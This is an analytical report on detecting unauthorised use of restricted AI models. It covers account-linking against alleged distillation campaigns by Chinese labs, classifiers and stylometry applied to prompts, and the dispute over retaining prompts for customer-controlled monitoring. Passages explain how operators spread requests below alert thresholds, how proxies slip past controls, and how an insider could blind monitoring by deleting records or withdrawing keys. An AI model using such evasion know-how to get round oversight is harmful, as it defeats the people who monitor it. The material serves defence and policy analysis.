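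*From Noise to Signal* (2026) compared two ordinary security tools with small language models that read log entries and judged whether they looked normal. Of 51 anomalous scenarios, the rule-based tool Wazuh found 31% and the statistical tool OpenSearch found 25%. One of the language models, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, found 88% and raised only one more false alarm than Wazuh. This is promising, especially as much stronger models are now available. But a test with dozens of scenarios is too small to show whether the false-positive rate would be low enough for a developer with thousands of accounts. With 10,000 accounts, even one false alarm per 1,000 account-days would mean ten false alarms a day.

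Canale's detectors did worse on real sign-in records than on simulated data. In the simulation, his detector based on each user's past behaviour found 56% of attacks but raised 317 false alarms a day. When limited to ten, it found 7%. Combining tuned rules and giving less weight to common warnings raised this to 63%. He then ran his detectors on 58 days of real records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, where hired attackers had left known traces. Within the same limit, the detectors found the attackers' activity only once.

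Canale attributes this to the simulation having 35 log sources and complete tables linking people to devices, while the Los Alamos data had one source and no such tables. A developer that has only its own access log, which lists a contractor's account instead of a person's name, has data more like the Los Alamos data than the simulation's. Getting the contractor's sign-in records might therefore improve detection more than a better algorithm would.

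Approved security testers may also cause many false alerts. *ADR* (2026) describes a detector that monitored AI agents inside a company. Analysts judged 34% of its alerts to be real problems and 49% to be false. The other 17% were correct but harmless, and came mainly from the company's own staff testing its defences. The detector examined the agents' actions and was not designed to find outsiders using valid accounts. Still, most customers of a restricted cyber model are security testers, so a detector trained on ordinary office workers would probably flag too many of them.

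*AI-based Identity Fraud Detection* (2025), a research review, covered 11 articles on account takeover. It found that the field relies on too narrow a range of datasets, that methods often do not transfer to real use, and that users keep changing their behaviour. A developer therefore has to measure its own detection rate rather than adopt a published one.

To test the detector, staff can use some approved accounts in place of their owners, with the owners' consent, and count how many it flags. Nandan and colleagues also recommend regularly checking a random sample of events that raised no alert. Random checks work much better for a small release. A random sample of 100 accounts has about a 5% chance of including a compromised one if 5 of 10,000 accounts are compromised, and a 67% chance if 5 of 500 are. The check only helps if the investigator can recognise an intruder's use, which may require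 asking the owner whether they used the account on particular evenings.

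## Linking many accounts to one operator

An operator who spreads requests over thousands of accounts can stay below the alert threshold on each one. To find such an operator, a developer has to look for accounts that share something unusual, such as a payment card or activity that regularly starts at the same minute.

The best-documented cases involve distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers often distil their own models to make cheaper versions. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models without permission. Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Claude was on general sale elsewhere, but Anthropic does not offer commercial access in China. The average use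 per account was

16,000,000 / 24,000 ≈ 670 exchanges

*Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*, from Fox News, reports that Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said the activity had lasted from weeks to months. Over 30 days, 670 exchanges come to about 22 a day, while Carla's account in the earlier example averaged 120. A volume threshold low enough to catch this would also flag a large share of ordinary customers. Comparing an account with its own past use doesn't help either if the operator opened the account, because the past use is also the operator's.

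The number of exchanges per account varied widely. Anthropic says Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts for its 3.4 million exchanges, an average of more than 3,400 per account. A detector that scores accounts individually might have flagged some of them.

| Company | Exchanges | Evidence that Anthropic names |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Identical traffic patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. Request metadata led to particular researchers. |
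| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Request metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure. The timing fitted the company's public product plans. |

Request metadata is the information that accompanies a prompt, such as the name of the program that sent it. Anthropic does not say which metadata it used.

### Joining accounts that share something rare

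Anthropic has not published its method for linking accounts, but the usual approach is to connect any two accounts that share a feature. Accounts connected directly or through other accounts form a cluster, which the developer then examines as if it were a single customer.

Some shared features mean much more than others. Thousands of unrelated customers use the same Python library, but few share a payment card. A simple weight for a shared feature is

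*w* = ln(*N* / *n*)

where *N* is the number of accounts and *n* is the number that have the feature. This is the rarity score from the previous section, applied to the whole population of accounts instead of one account's history. The developer adds up the weights of everything two accounts share and keeps the line between them only if the total exceeds a threshold.

Cards and network addresses either match or don't. Prompts need a measure of similarity, because an operator's software may change a few words each time. One common method breaks each prompt into overlapping runs of, say, five words and calculates

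similarity = runs in both prompts / runs in either prompt

If two prompts have 40 different runs each and share 30 of them, the similarity is 30/50, or 0.6. Anthropic gives an example of a prompt it saw in many variations, which asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its insights with complete reasoning. Such a request looks ordinary on its own, but it looks suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

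Ten thousand accounts form about 50 million pairs. A program can avoid comparing them all by building an index that lists the accounts that use each card, address or prompt template, then comparing only accounts that appear in the same list. It can also skip the longest lists, because a feature shared by many accounts is weak evidence that any two of them have the same operator.

### An example with six accounts

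In this invented example, a developer monitors 10,000 accounts and flags any that send more than 500 requests a day. Accounts A to F each send 250, so none sets off an alert. The table shows what they share.

| Shared feature | Which of the six | Accounts with it, out of 10,000 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment card | A, B | 2 | 8.5 |
| Prompt template | A, B, C | 3 | 8.1 |
| Starts at 01:17 and stops at 04:52, five nights running | C, D | 2 | 8.5 |
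| Network address | D, E, F | 300 | 3.5 |
| Python library | All six | 4,000 | 0.9 |

The developer sets the threshold for a link at 6. A and B share a card, a template and a library, so their total is 17.5. C's total is 9.0 with each of them and 9.4 with D. These four accounts form a cluster that sends 1,000 requests a day, twice the limit for a single account.

D, E and F total only 4.4 with one another, so the program does not link E and F to the rest. This is correct because the network address belongs to a shared office building, where E is an accountant and F is a design studio. If the developer had linked accounts on any shared feature, all six would have formed one cluster, and banning it would have cut off two innocent customers. The outgoing address of a large cloud company causes the same problem on a larger scale.

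Unrelated accounts can share rare features too. A and B may share a card because a consultancy pays for two clients' accounts, and three customers may have copied the same template from an obscure online guide. D's place in the cluster depends almost entirely on the timing, so an investigator should look for a second, independent link before treating D as part of the operation. Coincidences are also common in a large population. If one in a million unrelated pairs passed the threshold by chance, 50 million such pairs would produce about 50 false links.

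### From a cluster of accounts to a named company

For each campaign, Anthropic claims that certain accounts shared an operator and that a particular company was behind them. Its own logs can support the first claim well, but the second needs evidence pointing to a specific person or organisation outside its systems, such as the metadata that matched Moonshot's senior staff. Anthropic expressed high confidence in its attributions and said that, in some cases, industry partners had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

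Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic's February report does not identify the accounts, the addresses or the partners, and does not estimate how often its tools wrongly link unrelated customers. Anthropic is the only source for the number of exchanges, the fraudulent nature of the accounts and the names of the companies. It also has an interest in these claims, because it uses the campaigns to argue for export controls on advanced chips. The timing of MiniMax's campaign is easiest to check against public information, though a match with a product schedule is weak evidence by itself.

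Anthropic says it detected the MiniMax campaign while it was still active, before MiniMax released the model it was training, but does not say how long the campaign had been running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Such a switch would be only modest evidence for linking accounts, since many customers try a new model at once. If a fifth of all accounts switched that day, the shared switch would have a weight of ln 5, or 1.6. But once other evidence has linked the accounts, a coordinated switch helps to confirm that someone is directing them together.

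None of the three companies had replied to Fox News by the time it published. TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* also found no public response from them. The Chinese embassy called similar accusations in an April White House memo "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*.

In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of covertly distilling its models through false accounts. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times when the newspaper published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called the allegations an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and said distillation was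 a widely used technique. Anthropic agrees that it is widely used, and Tian's argument does not address the alleged use of false accounts. Fortune (2026) described the boundary between illicit distillation and standard industry practice as unclear. That matters for deciding whether the training was wrong, but much less for deciding whether one operator controlled the accounts.

### When the operator is a reseller

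A cluster of linked accounts may contain many unrelated users. Anthropic describes a proxy service that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation with requests from unrelated customers. Shared cards and addresses would link these accounts to the service but would not show which customer sent each request.

In a May 2026 article for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, describes a large trade in "transfer stations", servers that forward requests from customers in China to American models. Professors, students, programmers and hobbyists use them, often for about a tenth of the official price. Qian argues that Anthropic and the White House misread this market by presenting proxies as tools of a few AI companies. Her account draws partly on informal conversations and public discussions among developers, so it is better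 evidence of how the market works than of its size.

If Qian is right, a developer that treats every cluster as one company's campaign will attribute some ordinary users' requests to that company. It can reduce the error by clustering twice, first by payment and network to find the service and then by prompt pattern to separate its customers. The second step works for an AI company that sends thousands of similar prompts, but it works poorly for a customer who sends 40 requests about different things.

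Qian says Clio, an Anthropic system that looks for patterns across conversations, found a network of automated accounts that used similar prompts to write spam for search engines. A harmful task split into innocent-looking parts across several accounts would be much harder to find, because the parts need not resemble one another.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) supports some of her claims. When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 accounts that it linked to Alibaba, the traffic moved to a second pool of accounts, some of which also carried requests from DeepSeek and another Chinese company, Xiaomi. Proxy services also use API keys stolen from legitimate companies, so an account in a suspicious cluster may belong to a victim.

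In two cases in the September report, it was even harder to tell who was using the model. According to Anthropic, Moonshot secretly forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude and returned the answers as if its Kimi model had written them, so those customers didn't know they were using Claude. SenseTime trained on transcripts it had bought from data vendors. Account-linking may find the intermediary that collected such transcripts, but not the company that bought them, because the buyer never had to send a request.

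Anthropic also says that MiniMax set up a proxy service through a shell company. The evidence Anthropic has made public is circumstantial. The service offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and no Chinese models, not even MiniMax's own.

### Reports since February

Anthropic's later figures are enough to calculate the average use per account in several campaigns. The first row comes from a letter to US senators that the Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts* reported in June, and the others come from Anthropic's September report. Zhipu is known outside China as Z.ai.

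| Campaign in 2026 | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | Over 25,000 | 26 |
| Alibaba, busiest day | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | 860 |
| Moonshot, ten days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 6 |
| Zhipu, ten days in June | 770,609 | 273 | 280 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | 13 |

Moonshot's forwarded requests would be almost impossible to detect from the number of requests on each account, since many individual programmers send more than six a day. Alibaba's accounts might have stood out on their busiest day even without being linked to one another.

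Anthropic's September report also gives a much larger total for Alibaba, over 151 million exchanges between May and July. Even if all of the 28.8 million in the letter fell within that period, about 122 million would remain. To generate them between 6 June and 31 July, Alibaba would have needed to average 2.2 million a day, not far below its peak. It may have done so, but Anthropic may also have linked more accounts to the company after it wrote the letter, in which case the earlier count was too low. Totals like these depend on how many accounts the developer has linked.

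Other American developers have reported similar activity. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation in 2025, according to Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026). In February 2026, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security, an online law and policy journal. The Hacker News reported that Google had disrupted attempts to extract the reasoning of its Gemini models with more than 100,000 prompts. These disclosures make it more likely that such campaigns exist, but they don't independently confirm Anthropic's account counts.

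On 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI named six Chinese companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. Some details are doubtful. The advisory lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic did not release that model until September 2025.

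The agencies advise developers to watch for new accounts that immediately use their maximum allowance, subscriptions with far more use than expected for their price, and traffic on the scale of a large business. The first two signs could also point to a reseller who divides one subscription among many customers.

### What companies gain by sharing indicators

An indicator is a piece of technical evidence that another company can search for, such as a network address, an email domain or a prompt template. Anthropic says it shares indicators with other AI developers, cloud companies and authorities. Sharing helps most when each company holds only part of the evidence. Suppose one developer has banned 40 accounts that used the same prompt template, and a second developer has a single account that uses it but otherwise looks normal. If the first developer shares the template, the second has a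 reason to investigate that account.

Evidence of a single operation can be split between developers, as it was in Zhipu's campaign before the release of its GLM 5.3 model. Anthropic says Zhipu's researchers wrote hacking challenges, had another American developer's best model solve them, and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the answers. Anthropic's log would have contained the grading and the other developer's log the solutions, so neither log alone would have shown the whole operation.

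The agencies recommend matching activity across developers, cloud platforms and aggregators (services that give customers one connection to many companies' models). Cloud platforms may hold logs that the developer lacks. Aggregators are a particular gap because, according to the agencies, some automatically obscure information about the user.

Shared indicators go out of date and can spread mistakes. A home internet address that a proxy service used last week may belong to an ordinary customer this week. If one developer wrongly lists a customer's card, several others may suspect the same person. A company that receives an indicator should therefore weight it based on how common it is among its own accounts, as it would a feature it had found itself. Companies can avoid sharing actual card numbers by comparing codes made from them with a shared secret key, like the per-user identifiers described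 earlier.

The White House's April memo promised to share information with AI companies and help them coordinate, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Uren (2026) argues in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* that resale is too profitable for such measures to have much effect. He thinks action against particular companies would be a better deterrent, but doubts the US government would risk it. Even if sharing information doesn't stop the market, it could help a developer notice an operator sooner, though the operator may later come back with new accounts.

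### What carries over to a restricted model

Opening 20,000 accounts is much harder when a model requires approval of every organisation. In its September report, Anthropic said it had seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, but this covers only what Anthropic detected, and only one kind of unauthorised use. Qian's article describes suppliers who have found ways around every control that American developers have added, including identity checks. A few false applications could therefore still get through vetting.

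Linking accounts is also more reliable in a small programme. With 500 accounts there are about 125,000 pairs, so a coincidence that affects one unrelated pair in a million would produce 0.12 false links on average, compared with 50 among 10,000 accounts. A developer can therefore investigate every link. It can also compare applications before granting access, for example by looking for two supposedly unrelated researchers who applied from the same device. This is most useful for tiers that accept individuals, such as Anthropic's Defense Access and OpenAI's Daybreak Blue.

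A reseller behind an approved customer is harder to detect, because many people then share one vetted account and there may be no second restricted account to link it to. But the developer can compare the account with those on its ordinary models, including accounts it has banned. Anthropic's September report describes an ordinary Claude account that relayed messages for more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. Anthropic traced the operator's sign-ins to proxies that a banned group of fraudulent accounts had also used. A similar match on an approved security firm's account would be a strong reason to ask the firm who was sending its requests.

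The same comparison might have helped in April if members of the Discord group signed in to the contractor's account from home, because their home IP addresses could then have appeared on both that account and their personal Claude accounts. An employee of the contractor who also has a personal account would produce the same match, so the useful sign would be several unrelated people's addresses on one work account. If all requests passed through the contractor's own systems, only the contractor could have made the comparison.

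Claims by resellers are weak evidence that a restricted model has leaked. Qian cites an audit of 17 proxy services by researchers at Germany's CISPA Helmholtz Center, who found that services often substituted a different model for the one they advertised. The services' "Gemini-2.5" scored 37% on a medical test, compared with 84% for the official version. A reseller who advertises Mythos may also be providing a different model. A developer could test the claim by buying access, sending a unique harmless phrase and searching its own content log for it. If the phrase appears, the developer can identify the account that the reseller is using. If it doesn't, the reseller may be using another model, or Mythos through a cloud platform whose logs the developer cannot search.

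## Reading prompts and outputs, and the dispute over keeping them

An access log can show that Carla's account sent 240 requests last night, but not what they were about. The developer's software has to read the prompts and outputs to find that out. Developers do this mainly to catch misuse, and it works much less well for finding unauthorised users.

### How classifiers read a conversation

A classifier scores how likely a piece of text is to belong to some category, such as requests for malware, and the system responds if the score passes a threshold. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) explains that the company's classifiers are themselves Claude models, either specially trained or given instructions for the task. Several can run at once, each checking for a different harm. When one detects a probable violation, the system can add instructions that change how Claude answers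 or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the answer.

One exchange may look harmless and still be part of an attack. Suppose somebody asks how a hospital's sign-in page works, then which flaws its software has, then for a script that tries many passwords. A security tester might ask any of these. If an attacker is three times as likely as a tester to send each such request, and 1 account in 1,000 belongs to an attacker, the odds that this is an attacker after *n* requests are

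odds = (1 / 999) × 3ⁿ

That gives a probability of 0.3% after one request and 87% after eight. The second figure is too high because the formula treats each request as independent evidence, and a tester who asks the first question is likely to ask the others too.

To review whole accounts, Anthropic uses what it calls hierarchical summarisation, in which a model summarises each interaction and then analyses the summaries together. This can reveal misuse such as an automated influence operation whose posts look acceptable one by one. Summaries also save computing power, which matters when classifiers process trillions of tokens, but they can lose important details. A summary such as "user asked for help with a web page" would omit that the page imitated a bank's sign-in form.

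Attackers can spread their work even more widely by using AI agents. In one operation against roughly 50 organisations, an agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026). Software that reads only one agent's conversation may miss most of such an attack.

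### Harmless requests from the wrong person

All these methods estimate how harmful the use is, so they have nothing harmful to detect when an outsider builds simple websites, as the Discord group reportedly did. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 ordinary requests. An intruder and an approved user who each send 200 ordinary requests have the same 18% chance of causing at least one alert, so an alert doesn't help tell them apart.

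On a restricted cyber model, classifiers may flag approved users more often than intruders, because a penetration tester may ask for working exploits all day.

Reading content does help when an intruder's requests are unusual for the account. Permiso turned on full logging for its bait account because earlier victims of similar intrusions had not, and could not see what the intruders had asked for. *A Single Cloud Compromise Can Feed an Army of AI Sex Bots* (Krebs on Security, 2024) reports that Permiso recorded more than 75,000 successful requests over two days, nearly all for sexual role-play. Even a dozen such requests would stand out on a bank's account. Requests to build websites would be a weaker clue on an evaluator's account, because building one is a reasonable way to try out a model.

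### Whether writing style can reveal a change of user

If a friend borrows Carla's laptop, the friend's prompts may be worded differently from hers even when the subject is the same. Detecting the change of user from wording requires people to have stable habits. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), which studied conversations from Bing Copilot and the public collection WildChat, found that individual users' habits persist. It also cites research in which people's way of expressing themselves settled within their first three to five conversations. According to the survey *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), researchers already look for sudden changes of style on social media as a sign that somebody has sold or automated an account.

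It is harder to identify who wrote a prompt than who wrote a post because prompts are short and mostly instructions. In *PromptPrint*, Patel, Narayan and Patel (2026) collected 20 prompts from each of 1,034 WildChat users, with a median length of 98 characters. In each round of testing, a system trained on earlier prompts from about 828 users had to identify which of them had written a new prompt. Its first guess was right 64.2% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing.

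That figure applies only when the author is one of the known people, and a developer looking for an intruder cannot assume that. Patel and colleagues also tested whether a system could reject strangers. At the threshold where the two error rates were equal, the best method wrongly rejected 38% of genuine users' prompts and wrongly accepted 38% of strangers' prompts. If Carla sends 120 prompts a day, it would wrongly reject about 46 of them. At a stricter threshold that accepted only 1% of strangers' prompts, no method recognised more than about a fifth of the genuine ones.

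In one way this test was harder than a developer's task. It compared each stranger's prompt with every known user and kept the closest match, while a developer checking Carla's account needs to compare it only with Carla's past prompts. A developer can also average many prompts. For the method with the 38% error rate, the average scores of genuine and strangers' prompts were *d*′ = 0.671 standard deviations apart. If the scores followed bell curves and each prompt gave independent evidence, averaging *n* prompts would reduce the error rate to

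Φ(−*d*′√*n* / 2)

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below *x*. This comes to 37% for one prompt and 7% for 20. But 20 prompts from one afternoon often concern one project, so they are not independent. When Carla starts a new project, all 20 may look unlike her at once.

Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026), in *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, got weaker results for WildChat users with a more realistic test. They tested whether a developer could identify people who use an anonymising proxy. They treated the newest quarter of the conversations as anonymous and compared each with older conversations by known users. Some of the anonymous authors did not appear in the older records.

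| Conversations | Known users | Users identified in at least one conversation | Strangers wrongly matched at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat, general use | About 500 to 1,500 | Up to about 10% | 10% |
| SWE-Chat, programmers using coding agents | About 30 | 50% to 75% | 10% |

The programmers are more like the users of a restricted cyber model, but 30 people is a small sample, and a short list of candidates makes each person easier to identify. The researchers removed file paths, web addresses and repository names, but the subject matter probably still helped, because somebody who works on the same program for months will keep asking about the same things. *PromptPrint* may report higher figures for WildChat partly because the filters it lists do not remove repeated prompts, which would make people who reuse a template easy to recognise. Pham and colleagues removed most such repeats.

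The two studies also got different results on whether rewording hinders identification. When Patel and colleagues had a program paraphrase every prompt, the share of correct first guesses fell from 64.2% to 42.9%. In the test by Pham and colleagues, rewriting made almost no difference to the identification rate. This is probably because *PromptPrint* relies heavily on word choice, while the other system compares meaning, which a paraphrase preserves.

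A developer might also want to know how many people share one account. Pham and colleagues tried to group anonymous conversations by author. They scored the results by how many conversations in each group had the same author and how many of each author's conversations were grouped together. On a scale where 1 is perfect, standard methods scored 0.4 to 0.6 and random grouping scored 0.1 to 0.3. The standard methods are therefore too inaccurate to tell whether 75 or 83 people are using an account.

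Longer texts reveal more about who wrote them. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports that the strongest models can identify who wrote many stories, news articles and opinion pieces from a single text, without web access or a list of candidates. This probably requires the writer to have published enough for the model to learn their style, which most bank engineers have not done.

A style check can therefore give a developer a reason to look more closely at an account, but it is too unreliable to justify cutting somebody off. Its accuracy on a restricted model is also unknown. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* warns that findings from WildChat may not apply to average users, and security work often involves scripts and agents that write most of the prompts. If Carla's friend ran Carla's usual scanning program, it would send the same prompts as if Carla had run it.

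### What only stored content can show

Software that discards each request after examining it cannot compare new requests with earlier ones. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* gives this as the reason for storing data, and says that the most sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks across several sessions and accounts. The company also mentions stolen business credentials, which are hard to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour.

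Some of this would be possible without keeping any prompts. In the hospital example, the software could update the odds after each request, save the new figure and delete the text. That would catch a pattern the developer already knows about, with much less risk to privacy.

It would not help with a threat that the developer learns about later. Suppose a developer discovers on 20 November that attackers have been using a certain phrase to get past its safeguards. To find out who used the phrase on 5 November, the developer has to search that day's prompts. Stored text also helps to clear people, because the developer cannot tell from a high score alone whether Carla was attacking a hospital or testing one that had hired her bank's security team.

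Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that Anthropic has argued for keeping prompts and outputs for a "meaningful period of time", but not specifically for 30 days. Thirty days would be enough for an intrusion like the one in April. If the group's first prompt dated from 7 April, it would have been kept until 7 May, 16 days after the Bloomberg report. But the earliest break-in by one of Anthropic's own models went undetected for about three months. If the company had kept those transcripts for only 30 days, it would have deleted the evidence long before it started looking.

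### The 30-day rule and the customers who objected

Many of Anthropic's customers were used to zero data retention when it introduced the rule with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. Metz, in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, quotes an Anthropic report in which the company said the policy would be unpopular and "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not adopt it too.

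The objections came largely from regulated industries such as banking. When a bank lets another company store its data, it has to tell its customers, revise contracts and satisfy internal rules on storage. Laws and professional rules also limit who may see certain material, such as privileged legal advice or drug-safety reports. According to Help Net Security, customers in these industries accepted that somebody should review suspicious use, but did not want Anthropic's staff to do it. Ansari notes more generally that checking each query affects users' privacy in a way that monitoring a model's training does not, and that the law on such checks is less developed than the technology.

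OpenAI used the dispute to distinguish itself from Anthropic. On 19 August it announced Private Safety Processing, which Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted with Anthropic's 30-day rule. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says that some recent deployments had required customers to let their provider keep sensitive content, which conflicted with many organisations' obligations. But OpenAI agreed with Anthropic that some serious risks become visible only across several interactions, and that software should therefore compare requests over time. They still disagreed about who should hold the text.

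Anthropic announced its own answer, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on 1 September. It said eligible customers would get zero data retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 until the system was ready. For these customers, it temporarily gave up the stored content it had called necessary in June. Perhaps it considered the risk small with large companies it knew well, or perhaps it needed to keep their business. The announcement did not extend the exception to Mythos 5, the more dangerous version.

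### How the two schemes work

Both schemes let software read the stored conversations while keeping the developer's staff out.

| | OpenAI: Private Safety Processing | Anthropic: Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Where the content sits | On infrastructure the customer controls. OpenAI is developing an option to use its own storage. | In the customer's own cloud account, for 30 days |
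| Who holds the keys | The customer, including for content in OpenAI's storage | The customer |
| What reads the content | OpenAI's automated systems | Anthropic's monitoring software, which the cloud company runs on Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud |
| Who receives an alert | The customer gets the full alert. OpenAI gets the category and severity. | The customer gets a "Safety Case". Anthropic gets an alert without the content. |
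| Whether the developer's staff may look | Only at what the customer chooses to share, except for images flagged as possible child sexual abuse, which the law requires OpenAI to report | No, if the customer has chosen fully automated review |

Anthropic's scheme still requires the data to be kept, but the customer stores it. Metz reports that software scans the stored conversations in occasional 15-minute sessions. When it finds a possible problem, it creates a Safety Case. Abdullahi writes in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta* that the Safety Case contains details such as the type of harm, the status of the case and the numbers of the flagged transcripts. It contains no prompts or responses. The customer's security team reviews the transcripts and reports back to Anthropic.

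It is not entirely clear how the team gets access to the transcripts. Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026), citing Anthropic's documentation, says the stored records are in a protected format that the customer's own staff cannot read directly. The team may therefore need a special tool to open them, or its own log of the same conversations.

Monitoring software can still read the text when the customer holds the encryption keys, because the customer normally gives a program permission to decrypt particular records. The customer can later withdraw that permission. This arrangement keeps out curious employees of the developer, provided the program does only what the developer has promised.

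Confidential computing could give customers better evidence of that. The program runs in a sealed part of a processor's memory that even the machine's operator cannot inspect. The processor calculates a hash of the program and signs it with a key built into the chip, a procedure called remote attestation. The customer compares the hash with that of an approved version and releases the decryption key only if the two match. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Sai Deep Tetali argues that such methods provide stronger guarantees than a company's policy alone. Tetali leads a team at OpenAI that builds privacy infrastructure, so the talk may indicate the company's direction.

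The talk also lists unsolved problems, including software updates and appeals. Every update changes the program's hash, so somebody has to inspect and approve the new version before the customer can trust it. If a customer appeals against a decision, OpenAI's staff can check the conversation only if the customer shares it. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* pointed out that in August OpenAI had not published enough technical detail for outsiders to check its claims about Private Safety Processing.

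### When the intruder works for the customer

Sending alerts to the customer usually makes sense. If a thief uses Carla's credential, the bank can ask her whether she made the requests, but the developer may not know her name. Anthropic says its software also looks for signs of stolen or leaked credentials, so some alerts should concern unauthorised access directly.

The arrangement works badly if the person who handles the alerts is involved in the misuse. Suppose Dan administers the bank's account and handles its Safety Cases. He lets friends use the model, and one of them asks for malware. The alert goes to Dan, who reports that it was an approved test. Anthropic knows that there was a case but cannot read the prompts, which would show that his report is false. A reseller posing as a security firm could hide misuse even more easily, because it would receive every alert about its own customers.

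The April access would have raised the same difficulty. If the contractor's account had used this system, any Safety Case would have gone to the contractor, and perhaps to a colleague of the person sharing the access.

A customer can reduce the risk by sending a copy of each alert to someone outside the team that uses the model, such as its internal auditors. The developer can also look for suspicious patterns in the customer's replies, such as explaining every case as approved testing within minutes. OpenAI keeps some power to act on its own, since it uses an alert's category and severity to decide whether to enforce its rules. Anthropic also receives an alert, but the published descriptions do not cover what it does if a customer ignores a case. In both schemes the developer can still check its access log for unfamiliar addresses or unusual volume.

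The protected format should prevent Dan from browsing his colleagues' prompts. But Exame says the customer controls the access rules and encryption keys, so an administrator may be able to stop the monitoring by deleting records or withdrawing a key. Anthropic would then have to notice that records were missing.

### What was available by December 2026

Anthropic opened Enterprise Frontier Safeguards as a public beta on 23 November. Eligible organisations can ask to join, but completing the request form does not guarantee access, according to Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*. The beta covers Anthropic's own platform, that platform's AWS version, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud. Help Net Security reported that support for Microsoft Foundry was still to come. The September announcement had also promised support for Claude Code and Claude Enterprise, but the November reports do not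 list either.

On Anthropic's own platform, the scheme applies to requests through the Messages API, the standard way for software to send prompts to Claude. According to Exame, it does not automatically cover data that other features store, such as uploaded files, the results of batch jobs and sessions of Anthropic's managed agents. A bank that uses those features has to check separately what Anthropic keeps.

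OpenAI planned to start rolling out Private Safety Processing in September and to publish a technical paper at the same time. As of December, there appears to be no public confirmation of either. Metz reported in November that OpenAI was offering zero data retention to eligible customers of its most advanced models and was running early tests of "private inference", which would hide prompts from OpenAI even while its models processed them. If OpenAI's monitoring could not read the prompts either, it would have to rely on checks inside the protected system or on records held by the customer.

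Neither company appears to have published figures on how much misuse its scheme catches or how many false alerts it produces, so it is too early to tell whether monitoring under the customer's control works as well as monitoring by the developer.

### Stored prompts as a target

Logs that help a developer find intruders are also worth stealing. For example, a restricted cyber model's content log might contain descriptions of unpatched flaws and working exploits for them.

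A 2026 trial by HD Moore, chief research officer of the security firm Dragos, showed that people read and exploit other companies' prompts. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* reports that Moore sent nearly two million prompts through AI services between July and November. Each contained decoys such as AWS keys, web addresses and links to private code. According to UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*, which relays an Ars Technica report, Moore put each decoy in only one request to one provider, so any use of a decoy showed which request had leaked.

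Moore found signs of break-ins at at least three companies that host AI models. The most serious involved around 200 AWS keys, which attackers stole in the second half of October, according to Under30CEO's *AI Data Privacy Gap*. The attackers tried some of the keys within hours and made tens of thousands of calls to AWS with them. They also tried to turn on models in Bedrock and to create new users to keep their access. The three hosts did not know about the break-ins until Dragos told them.

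Some of the leaks came from ordinary logging. Moore sent identical requests for the same model through different resellers and tracked which routes led to later use of the decoys. He concluded that some resellers recorded prompts and passed them on. A Chinese AI developer's systems visited the secret web addresses in more than half of the requests he sent to its models between July and October. The share was about two thirds for requests marked "no data collection" or zero data retention, so the marking gave no visible protection. An immediate visit might come from software that automatically opens links, but *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers* reports that somebody visited one address from China 24 days after Moore sent it, so at least the link must have been stored in the meantime.

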